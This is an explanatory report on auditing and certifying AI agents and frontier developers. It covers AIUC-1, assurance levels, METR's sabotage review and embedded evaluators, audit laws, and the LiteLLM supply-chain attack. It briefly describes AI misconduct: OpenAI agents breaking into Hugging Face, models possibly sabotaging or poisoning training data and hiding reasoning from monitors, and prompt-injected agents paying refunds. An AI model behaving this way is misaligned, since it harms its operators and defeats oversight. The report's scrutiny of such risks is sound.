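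Even 2,000 scenarios provide limited evidence about any one risk. If the evaluators had divided them evenly among three products and five kinds of risk, each combination would have had about 133. Even if one of those groups had no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.2%, and that bound would apply only to attacks like those tested. The number of scenarios also doesn't show how well the products did, but a buyer can ask for the technical results, which Sensiba lists among the documents that a certified company receives.

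In the announcement carried by Business Wire, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, says UiPath earned the result through "rigorous evaluation". Schellman had the access needed to judge this, but UiPath was its client for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001. UiPath was also a "founding technical contributor" to AIUC-1. Its experience may have made the requirements more practical, but contributors can also favour requirements they already meet.

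### Which agent the certificate covers

Zeltser, a security executive who has also written about SOC 2, warns that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The company seeking the certificate therefore decides what counts as an agent and which agent, tools and data flows to submit. The shop could leave out the warehouse copy, for example. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

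AIUC has since offered definitions in its response to the Financial Stability Board, but not in the standard's requirements. It distinguishes an agent from the larger system around it and, like Brundage and colleagues, warns against judging that system by its model alone.

The same problem arises when a company buys a certified agent and sets it up itself. Suppose the shop replaces its home-made agent with a certified product, then writes its own instructions and connects the payment service. The supplier's certificate may be good evidence about the product's defences, but the testers never saw the shop's refund limit. AIUC says a supplier's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use has suitable settings and controls. Requirement E017 covers a document that would tell the shop which security tasks remain its own, but the requirement is optional and the document is a "may" control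 within it.

Zeltser also advises buyers to look closely at domains C and F, where he says documentation alone can satisfy controls that involve judgement. This is only partly true of domain C in the July text, because C010, C011 and C012 require outside testing every three months. His warning fits domain F better, because both of its requirements allow a company to "implement or document" safeguards, and the main evidence is the model developer's own test results. The shop could therefore meet both requirements without anyone testing its agent for the misuse that domain F covers.

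### AIUC's several roles

In most descriptions of the scheme, AIUC runs the test attacks on the agent, though a buyer who sees a large audit firm's name beside the certificate may assume that the firm did.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing and revising the standard | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Accrediting the auditors | AIUC |
| Choosing the auditor | The company that wants the certificate |
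| Helping to close gaps | AIUC or the auditor, depending on the account |
| Running the technical tests | AIUC |
| Examining the evidence | The accredited auditor |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Selling insurance for agents | AIUC |

A national accreditation body can check the bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC accredits its own auditors, so confidence in them depends largely on confidence in AIUC. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software-quality website, describes AIUC's standard as a commercial initiative of one small company.

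Schellman says it has no conflict of interest because it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant. This answers a fair concern about Schellman, but not the concern about AIUC. By Schellman's own account, AIUC's staff help a company prepare and then test the result, so a harsh test report would also reflect badly on the help they gave.

Critics have focused on insurance. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that AIUC has conflicts of interest at every step, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too favourable. AIUC can likewise earn more by certifying more agents.

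AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because the company would have to pay claims for losses caused by agents it certified. An ordinary certifier that approves a weak agent may suffer only a damaged reputation, perhaps years later. An insurer also learns which failures cost money and can use that to improve its tests.

The founders' argument has merit, but the incentive is limited in three ways. It applies only to agents that AIUC insures, and a company can want the certificate without the policy. It also covers only insured losses, which may not include the harm to a customer whose address leaks. Finally, its strength depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, which sells AI security tests, reports that AIUC works with an insurance carrier and earns a commission plus a contingent commission. An ordinary commission grows with sales, while a contingent commission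 usually depends on how profitable the policies are. High claims would therefore reduce AIUC's income, but the carrier would pay most of the cost.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says a certificate should never replace a buyer's own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1, because one company runs the tests for every certified agent.

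### Do certified agents suffer fewer incidents?

Nobody appears to have published evidence that certified agents have fewer incidents. The standard dates only from 2025, and its supporters cite how thorough the tests are, not how certified agents fared afterwards. The tests probably do some good, because companies fix the weaknesses they reveal.

Simply comparing incident counts for certified and uncertified agents could mislead. Companies that volunteer for certification may already be more careful, which would make the certificate look effective even if it changed nothing. They may also monitor their agents more closely and so report more incidents. A fair study would compare similar agents and count incidents the same way for both groups.

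Such a study would also need many agents. If 10% of uncertified agents had a serious incident each year and certification cut that to 5%, researchers would need about 435 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Insurance claims may eventually provide the data, if AIUC and its carrier publish them along with the number of agents insured.

### Other certificates

AIUC-1 has competitors, though most cover AI systems in general. HITRUST, best known for security certification in healthcare, offers an AI security certification that uses external assessors. The certification's topics include threat modelling, red teaming, and control over changes to models and the tools they use. It could suit the shop if the assessor included the refund tool in the scope.

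UL, a product-safety company, certifies AI products after reviewing documents, watching demonstrations and visiting sites, according to AI CERTs. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly visits, and UL can suspend it if the product changes. BSI uses measurable criteria to test the quality and safety of language models that companies have adapted for their own use. The shop could use that test to learn how well its model answers customers, but it would still need to test what the agent does with the payment service.

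On June 30, 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that it was adding AIUC-1 certification to its STAR Registry, which also holds companies' unaudited self-assessments. The listing makes certified suppliers easier to find, but it isn't a fully independent endorsement because, according to Sensiba, the Alliance helped develop AIUC-1.

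## Who audits the developers of the underlying models, and when does the law require it?

A company that builds an agent on a rented model inherits that model's weaknesses. It can test how the model handles hostile emails, but it usually can't examine the training data or the records of how the developer decided that the model was ready for release. If someone had tampered with the training data, or the developer had skipped one of its own safety tests, the company's auditor would probably never find out. Many companies rent the same model, so a single auditor could investigate the developer and let all of them rely on the result, which would avoid duplicate work.

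When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025, they found almost nothing that met their definition of such an audit. Outside evaluators mostly measured what a model could do or tended to do, and seldom examined how the company made decisions about safety. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and developers often updated their systems without giving evaluators access to the new version. Participation was voluntary, so evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes funding.

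### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit can tell how much confidence it justifies.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents and interviews | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states | These tests found no glaring problem in this system |
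| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems, safety documents, decision records, samples of training logs and interviews across departments | Months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company followed its stated practices in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, all relevant staff, and authority to examine anything | Several years, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed major training runs or large safety gaps |
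| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | That nobody has found an unknown way to evade the checks | The company complies, even if it has tried to cheat |

Suppose a developer promises never to release a model before testing whether it can help with cyberattacks. An AAL-1 auditor reads the policy and runs separate cyberattack tests for three weeks. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests and checks the release records to see whether staff followed the policy. An AAL-3 auditor watches training runs as they happen and accounts for the computing power they use, which would probably expose a second model that had skipped the tests. At AAL-4, the auditor checks the company's account of its computing power against the hardware, in case the company has falsified it.

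AAL-2 would also help the shop verify that the model it rents is the one the auditor examined, which it can't do alone. The auditor would derive a statistical signature from the audited model's outputs and compare it with the model customers receive.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They don't consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet, but they think that with large investments the methods might be ready in early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels, though they call these estimates very uncertain.

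Some of the people behind this proposal could profit from it. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which is partly funded by the AI Underwriting Company, the operator of the AIUC-1 certification scheme. The paper's other authors include two of that company's employees and three members of METR, whose work the paper cites as an early example of an audit. But the paper makes only modest claims for existing evaluators' work. It treats AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and acknowledges that such work wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

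### METR's review of a sabotage report

The AAL-1 example is METR's review of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of future models.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the non-public evidence METR saw. Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy of its report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour and the evidence behind a decision about Opus 4's autonomy. METR also interviewed key employees and had Anthropic complete a checklist of the assumptions the argument depended on. It followed up on some of the answers but couldn't publish them.

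METR agreed that the risk was low, but its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 couldn't carry out a complex deception without leaving signs, for example in the reasoning text it writes before acting. METR thought it possible, though unlikely, that the model could follow bad aims almost by instinct, without writing them down. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of METR's objections.

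The shop would learn little about the security of its refunds from a favourable review of this kind. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's susceptibility to prompt injection as one sign that the model couldn't reliably carry out complex plans. METR replied that this susceptibility had little to do with the model's capabilities. Neither organisation was trying to establish how often a hostile email would succeed, so a model could pass a sabotage review and still be tricked by such an email into paying refunds.

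### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators gained much deeper access during 2026, but the terms varied. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, conducted with access to the model's raw reasoning. METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had earlier taken part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

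After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days between July 29 and August 16. Two were METR employees and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they asked questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers' main sources were about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

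The researchers couldn't read all of this themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. The data was missing some relevant activity. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

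METR also acknowledged a conflict of interest that a fee ban can't remove. Its staff knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and this influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. They stood by their conclusions, but a company wouldn't have had the same influence if it could neither refuse an investigation nor choose the investigator.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's first arrangement followed in October, when six employees of the evaluator METR received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They had no access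 to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in this tier by reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. A reader who sees the words "independently evaluated" therefore needs to know the evaluator's tier.

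OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they can use unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Their tasks and terms differ:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
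- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

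*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The engagements are short, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This omission matters most to anyone who wants an audit, because even a modest audit includes that check.

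Evaluators also need employees to feel free to speak in interviews. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two employees said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk.

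METR's team at Anthropic has much of the access that Brundage and colleagues require for AAL-2, but it falls short of AAL-3 because it isn't allowed to examine model architecture. The Hugging Face investigation is harder to classify because the researchers had unusually rich evidence about one incident but made only three short visits and didn't examine the company's safety practices as a whole.

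### Where the law requires an outside examiner

All of these arrangements are voluntary. Laws that require an assessment differ on whether an outsider must do it and whether they apply to the underlying model or the finished system.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Who assesses | Against what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | The system's provider | The provider itself | The Act's requirements | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
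| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and many regulated products | The system's provider | A notified body | The Act's requirements and any relevant product law | The same limits under the Act |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | An independent third party, every year | The developer's published safety framework | Up to $3 million per violation |
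| California AB 1405, 2025 text | Auditors who carry out AI audits under state law | Not applicable | Rules for auditors | None for AI developers |
| California SB 813, 2025 text | Developers that volunteer | A private body that the state designates | That body's safety rules | Loss of certification |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | An outside auditor or evaluator | No common criteria | None |

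#### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Article 43 of the EU AI Act sets out how the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management, examines its technical documentation against the requirements and declares that the system conforms. A wrong assessment has legal consequences, but no outsider has to verify it before the system goes on sale.

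Some systems need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Providers of biometric identification systems, for example, can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied recognised standards or specifications. AI that forms part of a medical device or another regulated product goes through the product's existing assessment, which often involves a notified body.

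The shop's support agent would probably not be high-risk, because answering emails and issuing refunds aren't among the listed uses. If the shop built another agent to rank job applicants, the shop itself would probably have to assess that agent. A substantial change to the agent would require a new assessment, unless the shop had planned the change and documented it in the original assessment.

The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models and document adversarial tests, but the Act itself allows them to do this in-house.

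#### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of leading AI developers' safety practices, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. The audits start in 2028 and apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. Only a handful of companies now meet both conditions. The shop has no duties under the law, but the developer of its model may have some.

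The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own published framework. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) summarises what the framework has to cover:

- how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does in response;
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
- how it responds to critical safety incidents;
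- how it manages risks from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight;
- how it uses outside evaluators.

The developer writes the framework, so it can influence how demanding the audit is. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for six weeks and another promises to test "as appropriate". It is easier to catch the first breaking its promise, even if it is the more careful of the two. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness because the company sets many of its own criteria. The Illinois list makes it harder to leave out a subject, but a developer can still be vague about it.

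The public will get a redacted summary, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full report, so officials can spot a summary that is more favorable than the audit. Only the attorney general can seek penalties. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* gives the maximum as $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A developer might therefore care more about damage to its reputation. Separate prohibitions on materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework begin a year earlier, on January 1, 2027.

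From 2028, the shop could ask its developer for the published summary and check whether an auditor found problems with, for example, the protection of model weights. The summary probably won't help the shop estimate losses from prompt injection, such as a wrongly paid $200 refund, because the law concerns catastrophic risks.

#### California's bills and the White House accord

California's AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would require people who audit AI systems under state law to enrol with a state agency, where the public could report misconduct, but it would not require anyone to be audited. SB 813, in its original 2025 text, would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers voluntarily. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. That protection might attract more developers than certification alone would,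 but a lenient certifier could then weaken injured people's claims. The legislature took its last regular votes of the 2025–26 session in August 2026, so a bill that hadn't passed by then would have to start again.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The words "or evaluator" give the companies considerable latitude, because an evaluator can test one property of one model without auditing the company.

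OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its November agreements, so it may already have had some effect. But no law would penalise a company that signed the accord and then chose a narrow evaluation or stopped cooperating. Customers would have to notice and respond themselves.

### Objections to compulsory audits

#### Cost

Jeremy Kudon directs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies. In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), he calls the Illinois audits an "expensive requirement" for startups, some of which have no lawyers on staff. Most of this objection doesn't hold, because the requirement covers only companies above a revenue threshold. For the smallest company covered, a $600,000 audit, the top of the AAL-1 estimate, would cost 0.12% of annual revenue, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2%. The audits would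 also take staff time, which these figures may not include.

Kudon and others also worried that Illinois would depart from the laws in California and New York, which companies hoped would become a national standard. This concern is harder to dismiss, because if several states wrote their own audit rules, a developer might have to pay for overlapping audits that gave the public little more information. States could avoid this by accepting one another's reports. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless supported the Illinois bill, and the House passed it 110 to 0.

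#### Confidentiality

Developers have good reason to limit what auditors publish, because details of training methods could help competitors and details of dangerous abilities could help criminals. Auditors can also be attacked. According to METR, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

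An auditor can reduce these risks by controlling who sees what. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only selected staff may see. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work at the company's offices, use monitored computers or run tests in secure environments. They note that buyers of companies already use similar arrangements to examine trade secrets before a merger. There is less evidence for the most protected forms of AI testing. One system that combines secure hardware with protections for both developer and evaluator had been tried only on small models that weren't in live use.

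These measures protect the developer's secrets, but the public also needs to be protected from redactions that hide bad findings. METR's sabotage review offers a workable method. Anthropic marked each redaction in its report, and METR, which had read both versions, stated publicly that the redactions were reasonable. When METR thought readers needed more information about how Opus 4 compared with earlier models, Anthropic added a summary. Readers still had to take the redactions on trust, but they could rely on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

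#### Too few auditors

The shortage of auditors is a stronger objection. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, leaving some risks unexamined. He compares this with large banks, where regulators place whole teams of resident examiners. METR is also working at OpenAI, so two of the leading developers depend partly on the same small organisation and would be exposed to its blind spots.

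Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. The accounting firms have the staff and experience with confidential records, but they may have fewer people who can tell whether a model is concealing an ability during a test. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists for such tasks, and propose an accreditation programme to show who is competent. The Illinois start date leaves time to recruit, and funders are beginning to commit money. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

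Governments could employ the auditors themselves, and public institutes in the US and UK already test models before release. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with new models. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI oversight. They also propose a body that would inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work, much as a US board oversees the auditors of public companies.

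#### Audits that turn into box-ticking

Critics of compulsory audits fear both a lack of standards and overly detailed ones. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would make private auditors form "highly subjective" judgements without national standards. But if legislators prescribed a detailed list of tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and auditors might stop looking for anything else. Financial auditors have had detailed standards for decades and still missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard.

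Brundage and colleagues would standardise the steps of an audit and the form of the report, but let auditors choose their tests and follow up on surprises. This division is sensible because two auditors could reach different judgements and still give readers enough information to see why, though it means accepting some of the subjectivity that TechNet objects to. Brundage and colleagues also want to prevent developers from seeing or influencing the tests.

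However, an auditor who follows every step of a well-designed process can still be wrong about how a model will behave in use if the tests are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about behaviour outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to several agents working together. An auditor can therefore be more confident that a developer ran the tests it promised, or kept its weights behind the promised access controls, than that its next model will be safe.

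## What did security certification show in the LiteLLM compromise?

In March 2026, attackers published two releases of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from computers where they were installed. LiteLLM is widely used software that passes requests from applications and agents to more than 100 language models. Its maker, also called LiteLLM, advertised SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certification, which it had reportedly obtained with help from a start-up called Delve. Less than a week before the attack, an anonymous author had accused Delve of fabricating audit reports. The accusations don't explain how the attackers got in.

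### How the attackers reached LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, a free scanner for known software flaws. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system in late February and extracted an access token. Aqua, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the break-in and replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some, and the attackers kept their access.

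On March 19, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also tampered with trivy-action, an add-on that runs the scanner on the code-hosting site GitHub, by moving 76 of its 77 version labels to their own code. Projects that specified an old, trusted version of the add-on got the malicious code instead. It stole secrets from the machine and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected.

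LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated series of steps that tests and publishes its software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, describe three weaknesses in the pipeline:

- It didn't pin Trivy, meaning fix the exact version to use, so it could pick up a malicious one.
- All steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read data meant for other steps.
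- That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM's releases.

Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe the attackers got these credentials through the malicious scanner. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that the attackers apparently bypassed the pipeline and uploaded their releases directly to PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages. The attackers didn't change the main source code, so a reviewer reading the code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

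The first malicious release, 1.82.7, appeared on March 24 at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Both searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. The later release also ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM. TechInformed reports that a bug in it crashed a computer at the research firm FutureSearch, which led to the discovery of the attack. PyPI blocked downloads and later deleted both releases.

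### How long the malicious software was available

Published exposure times differ partly because they cover different products.

| Product | When users could download malicious copies (UTC) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy program, version 0.69.4 | March 19, 18:22 to 21:42 | Aqua Security |
| trivy-action | March 19, 17:43 to March 20, 05:40 | Aqua Security |
| Trivy images on Docker Hub, several versions | March 19, 18:24 to March 23, 01:36 | Docker |
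| LiteLLM on PyPI | March 24, from 10:39 for about 40 minutes | LiteLLM |
| LiteLLM on PyPI | March 24, 10:39 to 13:38 | Integrity360 |

The longer period in Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) includes images that the attackers added on March 22, after regaining access. The two LiteLLM figures do conflict. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. The safest period to use when checking a computer is the one in LiteLLM's advice to users, from 10:39 to 16:00.

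LiteLLM's notice does not give the number of affected machines. A week later, developers were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day. That rate would mean about 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 430,000 in three hours, but these figures would greatly overstate the number of victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and anyone who had pinned an older version was safe. LiteLLM's cloud service and official Docker image were also unaffected. The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, repeats a count of more than 1,000 affected business environments and a possible total of 10,000, but those figures are for the Trivy attack.

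The online shop could have been compromised without receiving a hostile email. If its engineers had rebuilt the support agent that morning with an unpinned copy of LiteLLM, the malware could have stolen the payment key and let the attackers issue refunds themselves. The engineers might not have known that they used LiteLLM, because some agent frameworks install it automatically.

### Which certificates LiteLLM had

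LiteLLM's web pages described its certificates differently. According to TechInformed, one page listed SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, while another offered reports for SOC 2 Type I, SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. An older copy of LiteLLM's data-security page listed Type I as complete and Type II as due by April 15, 2025. So the company probably got the Type I report first and the Type II report later, which would explain why accounts disagree.

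TechInformed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Delve handled the certification. DigitalToday, also citing TechCrunch, reports that LiteLLM had hired Delve twice for certification. Delve sells software that helps companies collect evidence and prepare for audits. TechInformed doesn't name the accountant who signed LiteLLM's SOC 2 reports or the body that issued its ISO certificate.

On March 30, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek both certifications again, with independent auditors and Vanta, a competitor of Delve. LiteLLM has since completed a new SOC 2 Type 2 report. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* credits an unnamed independent auditor and doesn't mention ISO 27001.

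### The allegations against Delve

Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal* that the accusations appeared on March 18. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), writing anonymously as an employee of a former client, alleges that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions before anyone had examined the evidence, and gave clients ready-made records of board meetings and security exercises that never took place. The article also alleges that the audit firms working with Delve approved reports without proper checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real controls or testing.

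DeepDelver's main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same awkward sentence about security software on employees' devices. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor concluded that incident response couldn't be tested because "there no security incidents", with the same word missing. All 259 also recorded no significant changes to staff roles. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its system.

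Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports or fakes evidence. Delve says that it gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for customers to edit, and that licensed, independent auditors then test the controls and issue the final opinion. It also argues that similar wording is normal when companies adopt the same standard controls, and that its ready-made meeting minutes are templates for customers to correct.

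Delve's explanation plausibly accounts for the 493 matching sentences, because clients of one platform would describe their controls in similar words. The matching test results are harder to explain. Even if each client had a 99% chance of no significant role changes during its audit period, the chance that all 259 had none would be only about 7%. But Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the leaked files were drafts, so the matching results could have been placeholder text that auditors were supposed to replace. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' own test records could settle this.

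Kaushik later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that Delve had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. He did not admit in the apology that anyone had fabricated a report. He said the company was removing some audit firms from its network, had stopped all automation that interacted with audits, and was offering free repeat audits. He also accused an attacker of buying Delve's service under false pretences and stealing the data for a smear campaign. Even if he is right about the theft, the stolen documents could be genuine.

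Delve and its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, have since parted ways, according to Infinity Compliance, but that business decision doesn't establish fraud. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, treats the dispute as unresolved. The published counts describe the leaked reports as a group, so they can't show what an auditor tested at LiteLLM.

### Could an audit or a checklist have found the weakness?

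A sound SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 audit could have found the weakness. An auditor who opened the pipeline's configuration would have seen an unpinned scanner running alongside the publishing credentials. But neither standard guarantees that an auditor looks there, because the company chooses its controls and the auditor checks only samples.

Suppose LiteLLM had listed the control "we scan our software for known flaws before each release". An honest auditor would have checked the scan logs and passed the control, even though the scanner could read the publishing credentials. If the control had been "each pipeline step can read only the credentials it needs", the same auditor would have found that LiteLLM didn't meet it. SOC 2 criterion CC 9.2 also covers managing suppliers, but a company could easily leave a free scanner like Trivy off its supplier list because it comes without a contract or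 an invoice.

Two checklist questions could have exposed the problem: does the pipeline pin every outside tool, and can any step except publishing read the publishing credentials? An engineer could answer both in minutes by reading the configuration. A broader item, such as the supply chain entry on OWASP's agentic list, might prompt the same questions, but a team could also tick it after thinking only about its model provider.

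The wording of the pinning question also matters, because a project that had pinned trivy-action to a version label could truthfully have answered "yes" and still received the malicious code when the attackers moved the labels. Aqua now recommends pinning to a full commit hash, which is a fingerprint of the code. However, a pinned tool doesn't receive security fixes until someone updates it. Keeping publishing credentials away from the scanner protects against more kinds of attack, because even a malicious scanner couldn't steal them. LiteLLM is now separating its pipeline steps and moving to short-lived credentials.

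Aqua's mistake on March 1 would also have been easy to miss on a checklist. Its staff had replaced credentials, so they could have ticked "credentials rotated" in good faith. Testing the old credentials would have shown that some still worked, if Aqua had a complete list of them.

Tests differ in whether they would have found LiteLLM's weakness before the attack.

| Test | Likely result |
|---|---|
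| Hostile emails sent to an agent | Nothing, because the attackers didn't need to manipulate a model |
| A scan of LiteLLM's source code | Probably nothing, because the weakness was in the pipeline |
| An automated check of the pipeline's configuration | The unpinned scanner, and possibly the exposed credentials |
| A penetration test that swaps the scanner for a harmless program and tries to read the credentials | Proof that the scanner could read them |
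| A comparison of each published package with the source code | Nothing before the attack, but a warning soon after the malicious release |

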